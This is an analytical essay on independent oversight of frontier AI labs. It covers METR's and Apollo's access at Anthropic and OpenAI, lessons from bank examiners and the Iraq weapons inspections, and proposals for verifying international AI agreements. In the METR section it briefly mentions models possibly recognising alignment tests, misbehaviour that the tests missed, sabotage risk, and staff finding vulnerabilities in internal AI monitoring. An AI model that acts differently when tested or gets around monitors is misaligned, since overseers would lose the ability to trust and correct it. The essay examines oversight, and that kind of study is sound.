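Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She asks what kind of employee could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

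If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule may be meant to prevent leaks, but it means OpenAI also learns who wanted to talk. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, a cautious employee would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation. That is a poor defence, because Altman had set a standard himself in September. The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for disclosing the terms, which Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions.

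A better defence of OpenAI's agreements is that trust takes time. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports for a year before it got desks there, and Anthropic's lowest tier gives the company more control over publication than OpenAI has over Transluce's or Apollo's reports. OpenAI's agreements are respectable as a first round. Mowshowitz welcomes them on those grounds but insists that they do not fulfil the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks for much less than Altman promised on 12 September, and did not mention that promise.

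Apollo seems unhappy with its access. In September it argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted far less. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". This account is brief and secondhand, but Apollo's public complaint during the pilot is some evidence that it is not trying to please OpenAI.

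### What METR has told Anthropic

Contracts show what an evaluator may say. METR's record at Anthropic gives some idea of what it does say when its conclusions are unwelcome.

In its first review, in October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning, because it thought Opus 4 could be doing a fair amount of simple misaligned thinking that Anthropic's tests didn't make obvious.

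In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It was concerned that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR's agreement rested partly on evidence outside Anthropic's argument, as it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

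METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. METR reviewed the report it had received, then wrote an updated review to cover the changes Anthropic was planning (METR, 2026). The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

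This does not mean METR thought the risk was high, but METR published the criticism even though it was embarrassing for a company whose cooperation METR needs. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. That doesn't prove Anthropic took the criticism well, since it also had a public promise to keep, but the bad review clearly did not end the relationship.

On 20 October, METR published another review of Anthropic's risk reporting, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises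 the review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

METR's work, published on 5 November, was much deeper. For about 11 weeks, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

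In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, on her own reading of the findings and of Anthropic's safety policy, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

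The finding about the threshold is better evidence of METR's independence than the finding about the doubled pace, because it is less flattering to Anthropic. It suggests that Anthropic had been slow to see what its own policy required it to watch for. The doubled pace alarmed safety researchers, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast.

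METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check very little of it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR's judgment may be right, but it is much harder to defend than one whose evidence doubters could examine.

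Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same thing, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could at least say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

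METR did disclose that its staff disagreed about some points, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. It also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Evaluators rarely admit to internal disagreement, and readers can tell from this admission that the missing evidence did not all support the same conclusion.

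None of these reviews shows how the agreement of 15 October works in practice. Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before Anthropic announced the new access, and McCandlish says the research on acceleration was separate from the embedding pledge. In November Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the new terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. If METR's first report under those terms is missing as much as was missing in November, the categories are not narrow.

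METR has also never had to tell Anthropic that one of its models is too dangerous. In four of its five reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, and in the fifth it said only that Anthropic had not made its case. If the risk really was low, METR would have reached much the same verdict in those four whether or not it was willing to contradict Anthropic.

### Six people and a bank

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners where they can notice problems early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

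In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, while large banks get teams of rotating examiners who follow decades of established procedure. He expects the result to be "sampling error dressed up as assurance", because he thinks METR will spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's access brings.

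He appears to be right about reading. At 50 hours per million tokens, six people reading full-time would finish fewer than five million tokens in a 40-hour week, about the length of a few of the longer transcripts from the July attack. Six people are far too few to establish that they have found every problem, but a team that small can find some quickly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI in October.

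The main difference is legal power, not size. An American bank cannot refuse to be examined. Federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them commits a crime. The regulator can fine the bank, remove its executives and order it to change its practices. METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could publish that conclusion, but it could not make Anthropic switch the model off.

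Legal powers do not guarantee that examiners will notice a problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the portfolio's figures out of standard reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up when other reports showed the traders' division exceeding its risk limits. The examiners had legal powers and a much larger team than METR's, but they still depended heavily on what the bank chose to send.

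Examiners who notice a problem may not press for it to be fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

Working inside a bank can also make examiners too friendly to it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about its failures before the financial crisis. They described a culture of deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up, and one said they had seen the deference set in within three weeks of starting the job. To limit this, the Comptroller's office rotates its lead examiners at large banks, and the law bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they stop examining it. METR's six employees will share an office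 with people who do similar work, often for much higher pay. A waiting period before they could take a job at the company would be easy to add to the agreement.

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, because it can tell the public what it found. American regulators keep their examination reports and ratings of individual banks secret, partly because a bad rating could start a run. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about the 31 findings. But an examiner can force a bank to act without publishing anything, while METR can put pressure on Anthropic only through publicity, so each redaction weakens that pressure.

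## Can an international inspectorate judge evidence that governments dispute?

A bank examiner's authority comes from the law of one country, but international inspectors report to governments that have no higher authority over them. Some of those governments also have intelligence services that reach their own conclusions. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, inspectors contradicted American and British intelligence on most of the important points and were right, but the two countries invaded anyway.

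Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 after Saddam Hussein's government stopped cooperating. They returned on 27 November 2002 under UN Security Council resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work, while the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Blix, a Swedish diplomat, had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

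By then the American intelligence agencies had issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission later investigated why the estimate was wrong. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report, compares the estimate with what the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of experts, found after the invasion. According to The Independent's *Chilcot report*, British Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in September 2002 that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

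| Subject | American or British claim | Inspectors on 7 March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most American agencies: for enriching uranium | Probably for rockets | Best explained by rockets |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq was trying to buy it | The documents about Niger were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq had tried |
| Chemical weapons | Probably a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes | None found beyond old munitions; much unaccounted for | No substantial stockpile |
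| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, and mobile laboratories to make them | No evidence found; much unaccounted for | No stockpile and no mobile laboratories |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the permitted range | The Al Samoud 2 did, and Iraq had begun destroying it | Some exceeded the permitted range |

### Tubes and forged letters

In 2001 the United States obtained samples of high-strength aluminium tubes from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. An army intelligence centre wrongly told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

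The IAEA could check Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets by investigating inside the country. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council, reports that centrifuge specialists studied design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and that inspectors interviewed the people involved. Iraq had copied the rocket from a few imported ones before 1987. Whenever the project stalled, a new committee changed the specifications, which helped explain why Iraq wanted such precise tubes. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

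CIA analysts dismissed Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. That was a reasonable response to a bare denial, which Iraq would have issued whether or not it was true. Years of consistent paperwork are much harder to fake. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, and thinks such a record has a 60% chance of turning up if they are for rockets and a 5% chance if they aren't. Finding the record should lower the analyst's confidence in centrifuges to 25%. But the presidential commission found that analysts treated both confirming and contradictory facts as support for their theory, until nothing could disprove it.

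The innocent explanation had inconsistencies too. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. It attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of a demanding boss. An inspector who expects an innocent party's records to be consistent will raise many false alarms.

The uranium claim was easier to test. A foreign intelligence service had told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium, and in October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. State Department analysts soon doubted them. In January 2003, President Bush repeated a British claim about African uranium before the CIA had examined the documents.

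When the IAEA got copies of the documents, it compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and consulted outside experts. The forger had used the wrong titles for officials, cited an outdated law and dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Finding these errors did not require secret intelligence. The CIA withdrew its reports on the alleged deal in April, after the invasion.

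A claim may be true even if a document supporting it is forged. Britain's 2004 Butler Review of the intelligence defended the broader statement that Iraq had sought African uranium, partly because an Iraqi official had visited Niger in 1999. ElBaradei had called only the "specific allegations" unfounded and promised to follow up any new evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, the Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, and learned that it had refused a private offer to help it get some from the Congo.

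### "Unaccounted for"

Blix had a harder judgement to make, because Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and had kept few records. By 14 February 2003, his teams had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far*. Iraq let inspectors in promptly but was less helpful in explaining the past. Blix told the Council in January, "It is not enough to open doors", according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003).

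In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, delivered on 7 March, Blix (2003) reported no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories or of underground chemical or biological facilities. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". UNMOVIC had sorted the open questions into 29 clusters and listed steps Iraq could take to resolve each one.

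That was good practice, because the inspected party then knew what would satisfy the inspector. But governments could also read the list as an inventory of hidden weapons. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said that reading it made his hair stand on end and left him more convinced of the need for action, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. Blix objected to that inference in June, too late to affect the decision to go to war. He told the UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003) that nobody should conclude that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". Material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant needs the same caution, since a gap may come from bad records or from theft.

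Neither chief inspector estimated how likely his teams were to have found a stockpile if there was one. Such an estimate would have been rough, but without it governments could not tell how much the empty searches should change their view. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a stockpile exists, and three months of inspections find nothing. Its confidence should fall only to 82% if the inspections had a 50% chance of finding the stockpile, but to 47% if they had a 90% chance.

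The governments' own tips were a better test. British intelligence had given the inspectors leads covering 19 sites, and UNMOVIC fully visited seven of them, according to the Iraq Inquiry. If each lead had a 40% chance of pointing to real weapons, the chance that none of the seven would do so is under 3%. Iraq might have moved the weapons before the inspectors arrived, but that explanation becomes less likely with each empty site. In an account of a conversation with Blair, also quoted by the Inquiry, Blix said that intelligence had led to "any result at all" at only three sites. None of the three had weapons of mass destruction.

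The Iraq Inquiry reports that by late February the British were "less confident" about the targets they were passing on. Yet the Butler Review, in a passage reproduced by Global Policy Forum, expressed surprise that neither ministers nor the agencies re-examined the intelligence as the searches continued to find nothing.

Blix told Blair in the same conversation that he personally tended to think Iraq still had hidden weapons, but that he needed evidence. He kept this mistaken hunch out of his organisation's reports, which is why they were right. He did not conclude that there were no weapons until late May 2003, after the occupying powers had questioned many Iraqis and offered rewards without getting a lead, according to a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

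Even with the extra months requested for inspections in Iraq, some questions might well have remained unanswered. Only 14 of the 54 private interviews that inspectors requested took place, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, and frightened witnesses are unreliable anyway. Even the Iraq Survey Group, which worked there under occupation, could not settle everything. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told senators in 2004 that he could not definitively rule out that Iraq had kept weapons stocks or moved them abroad, though he judged that no stocks existed, RFE/RL reported.

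### Right, and mostly ignored

An inspection can affect a decision only if some possible result would change it. It is hard to see what could still have stopped the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, other than Saddam's surrender or departure. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair learned on 4 March that American planners were considering 12 March as a start date. Two days later he told Chile's president that the United States would go ahead without the UN if asked to wait until April or May. According to Democracy Now!, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated the claim about the tubes to the Security Council on 7 March, just after ElBaradei had rejected it.

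There was a case for not waiting indefinitely. Blix thought outside pressure probably explained Iraq's prompt cooperation, and Straw argued that the military build-up behind that pressure could not last forever. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. These are reasons to keep inspectors in Iraq for years, as the UN's resolutions already provided, but they don't support the claim that Iraq had a stockpile in 2003.

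The inspectors did influence other governments. On 7 March most Council members wanted inspections to continue, and the United States and Britain never got the second resolution they sought. Blix presented his programme of remaining tasks on 19 March, when the inspectors had left and war appeared imminent, according to UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*.

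### On loan from governments

UNMOVIC's independence was partly a reaction to what had happened to its predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. These experts were often excellent, and in 1995 they uncovered the scope of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had been denying and concealing for years.

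But an expert lent by a government still works for that government. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. According to The Washington Post, some of the eavesdropping was done without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, largely to excuse its obstruction, and could now point to evidence.

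The Security Council set up UNMOVIC differently in December 1999. Its inspectors were UN employees, and a college of commissioners advised its chairman, Hans Blix. Governments could give it intelligence, but Blix insisted that UNMOVIC give nothing in return. The Council set aside a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue to pay for the work, so Iraq funded UNMOVIC but had no say in how it spent the money.

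Independence had drawbacks. Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the threat of war might politicize the inspections by increasing pressure for definite answers, and an edition of the same report cautioned that the new rules on intelligence and recruitment might hinder the work. The results do not suggest that the rules did much harm. On 7 March Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, and governments supplied that information.

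### Secrets the inspector cannot show

An inspectorate without spies depends on governments to tell it about hidden sites. In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea, which helped the agency justify its demand for a special inspection. But a government that shares intelligence may expose how it was gathered. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this risk deters states from reporting violations, and that an international body can help by analysing the intelligence while keeping it secret. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercial secrets.

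An inspectorate's finding is harder to defend when the evidence behind it is secret. From about 2005, the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that appeared to describe work on a nuclear warhead. The governments that had supplied the documents barred the agency from giving Iran copies of some of them, and Iran called them forgeries. An accused government cannot point out errors, such as a wrong date or an obsolete law, in a document it has never seen. Outside readers then have to trust both the inspectorate and the government that supplied the evidence, which has its own interest in the result.

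A government that supplies intelligence also chooses what to share. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that powerful states publicise violations selectively, because revealing how common violations are can encourage other states to break the rules. An inspectorate that follows a government's tips may therefore report every case honestly but still investigate that government's enemies thoroughly and its friends hardly at all.

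Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to verification. The risk is smaller if the inspectorate uses a tip only to decide where to look and bases its finding on what it collects there. It should also ask how many separate sources support a claim, because many reports from one source can look like corroboration. The American belief that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who made up his account. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon circulated nearly 100 reports from him, although American officials had no direct access to him.

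### Stopping an inquiry with a vote

Governments can oppose an inspector's findings without refuting them. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint mechanism with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Over the next two years the mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. On 26 October 2017 it concluded that the government had also released sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun that April.

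Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed the mechanism's renewal two days earlier, saying the Council should read the report before voting. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew it in November, and the mandate expired.

Some of Russia's criticisms had substance. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, for security reasons, and had collected no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft supposedly flew. They reported that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack, but did not establish whether this pointed to staging or to poor record-keeping in an emergency. But the sarin's chemistry matched material from Syria's own stockpile. Settling the dispute required further investigation. Russia proposed a text that would have kept the mechanism going and made it redo the work, but too few members supported it, and after the final veto nobody was left to answer the open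 questions.

The investigation resumed only because other states turned to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible, which led to the creation of the team that later investigated Douma. In March 2024 Russia again used its veto, this time to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries then set up their own monitoring team. It can keep publishing, but all its members are on one side of the dispute, so North Korea's supporters can dismiss its findings more easily.

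An inspectorate is safer if its mandate continues until a majority votes to end it. Such a mandate would have survived all of these vetoes. But the permanent members know this, and may refuse to create such a body.

### Observers who approve bad elections

Inspectors may also soften their conclusions for political reasons. Judith Kelley's *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) analysed more than 600 international election observation missions. Serious irregularities made observers more likely to criticise an election, so their reports carried some information. But some organisations endorsed badly flawed elections, and the irregularities alone did not explain which elections they endorsed.

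Election-monitoring organisations were more lenient when their member states were less democratic. Observers also went easier on governments with close ties to foreign donors and on countries that seemed to be making progress. Violence before the vote made an endorsement more likely, apparently because observers feared that criticism would provoke more of it. Observers were better at condemning open cheating than less obvious methods, such as rules that kept opponents off the ballot.

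The data cannot prove the observers' motives, and Kelley's measure of election quality draws on US State Department reports, which may themselves be biased. The pattern is still plausible. An observer who wants to prevent a riot has a humane reason to soften a report, but readers then mistake a judgment about public order for one about the vote. The observer should report the two separately.

Governments can also invite the observers they prefer. After the second round of Ukraine's presidential election in November 2004, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said the vote had fallen short of democratic standards, while observers from a Russian-led group of former Soviet states called it legitimate. Ukraine's supreme court was able to annul the result because it had evidence of fraud and the authority to act on it, which it could not have gotten by counting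 favorable and unfavorable missions.

### Inspecting another country's AI

No international inspectorate for AI exists. The United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it had agreed with China to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the talks simply an AI dialogue. Neither government announced that it would let any outside inspectors into its data centres.

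*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes and a series of international summits. The agency would begin by sharing information and later try out inspections of the largest data centres. The paper also describes how Soviet resistance to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on what each side could observe for itself using satellites, seismographs and spies.

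Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and infrared images show its heat, but neither can show whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes combining several methods that could fail independently: security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor them, and evidence from people, including whistleblowers. It also borrows the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its plans, here to make sure that no hidden room holds undeclared chips. Suppliers' records of specialised equipment could reveal a secret site. A state that spread its work over many small clusters would be much harder to catch with satellites, so the proposal would use whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to detect them.

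Many of these devices do not exist yet or have had little testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for them. This would ease the engineering problem but make the political one harder, because the more an inspector has to see in person, the more secrets the inspected country risks revealing. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

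One method would let each side check some of the evidence without taking the other's word. As training proceeded, a company would submit cryptographic fingerprints of its records and of saved copies of its models. Inspectors would pick stretches of the work at random, rerun them on a computer that both countries had examined, and compare the results. If a state had disguised a forbidden project as 5% of its declared chip-hours, checking 59 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This assumes that a rerun exposes every false entry and that the declaration includes every chip. National intelligence agencies would probably still have to find undeclared chips, and an AI inspectorate would then have the same problem with secret sources as the IAEA.

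### One neutral agency or two suspicious teams?

Arms control offers three main ways to staff an inspection.

| | Neutral agency | Each side inspects the other | Joint teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | IAEA | New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026 | Argentina and Brazil's nuclear agency, founded in 1991 |
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The agency, though states can reject individuals | Each government | The two governments, through a shared agency |
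| What can each side check itself? | What the agency may share | Whatever its own inspectors see | Evidence collected by the shared teams |
| Who handles disputes? | A board of governments, and sometimes the Security Council | A commission of the two governments | The shared agency's commission, with the IAEA also inspecting |

Having rivals inspect each other is attractive because nobody has to believe that anyone is neutral. An American expert has a strong reason to look hard for a Chinese violation, and the US government would believe its own expert's report of no violation more readily than an outsider's. But the same expert also has a reason to exaggerate, and the accused government will point this out.

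Suppose two teams examine the same 1,000 cases, of which 200 are breaches. The rival's team reports 90% of the breaches, but also reports a breach in 20% of the innocent cases. The friendly team reports 30% of the breaches and a breach in 1% of the innocent cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, they produce these results.

| What the teams report | Number of cases | Share that are real breaches |
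|---|---|---|
| Both allege a breach | 56 | 97% |
| Only the rival's team does | 284 | 44% |
| Only the friendly team does | 12 | 48% |
| Neither does | 648 | 2% |

The two teams agree in about 70% of cases, and their agreement is very good evidence. But in 126 of the 200 real breaches, only the rival alleges one. Readers learn little from such a split beyond what they could have guessed from the teams' loyalties. Rival teams are therefore better at reassuring both sides that a country has complied than at proving a breach.

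After the Korean War, a commission of four countries monitored the armistice. The UN side picked Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side picked Poland and Czechoslovakia. Evenly split, the commission often could not agree on what had happened, and its inspections stopped in 1956. The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had a thorough system of mutual inspection, but those inspections had ended long before Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile. The two governments argued over the accusation until the treaty collapsed in 2019.

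A neutral agency can report a conclusion even when the parties disagree. It also gives smaller countries, which would be affected by dangerous AI but have no leading laboratory, a source of information other than the US and Chinese governments. However, the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to inspect, would have the most influence over the choice of its director, its funding and the renewal of its mandate.

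For an agreement between the United States and China, the most promising arrangement is a joint team to collect evidence and a neutral body to resolve disputes about it. Experts from both countries would attend each inspection and sign a record of what they saw. A permanent secretariat with its own long-term staff would keep a sealed copy of the records. Each government could analyse its own copy, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the governments disagreed, the secretariat would refer the question to specialists from a list agreed in advance, and neither government could block publication of their answer.

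Neither government would have to act on the answer, but other countries could see which observations both sides had accepted and where their interpretations differed. The Security Council never had that information about Iraq's tubes. The specialists could also name the further test that would settle the matter, so a government that refused it would have to do so publicly.
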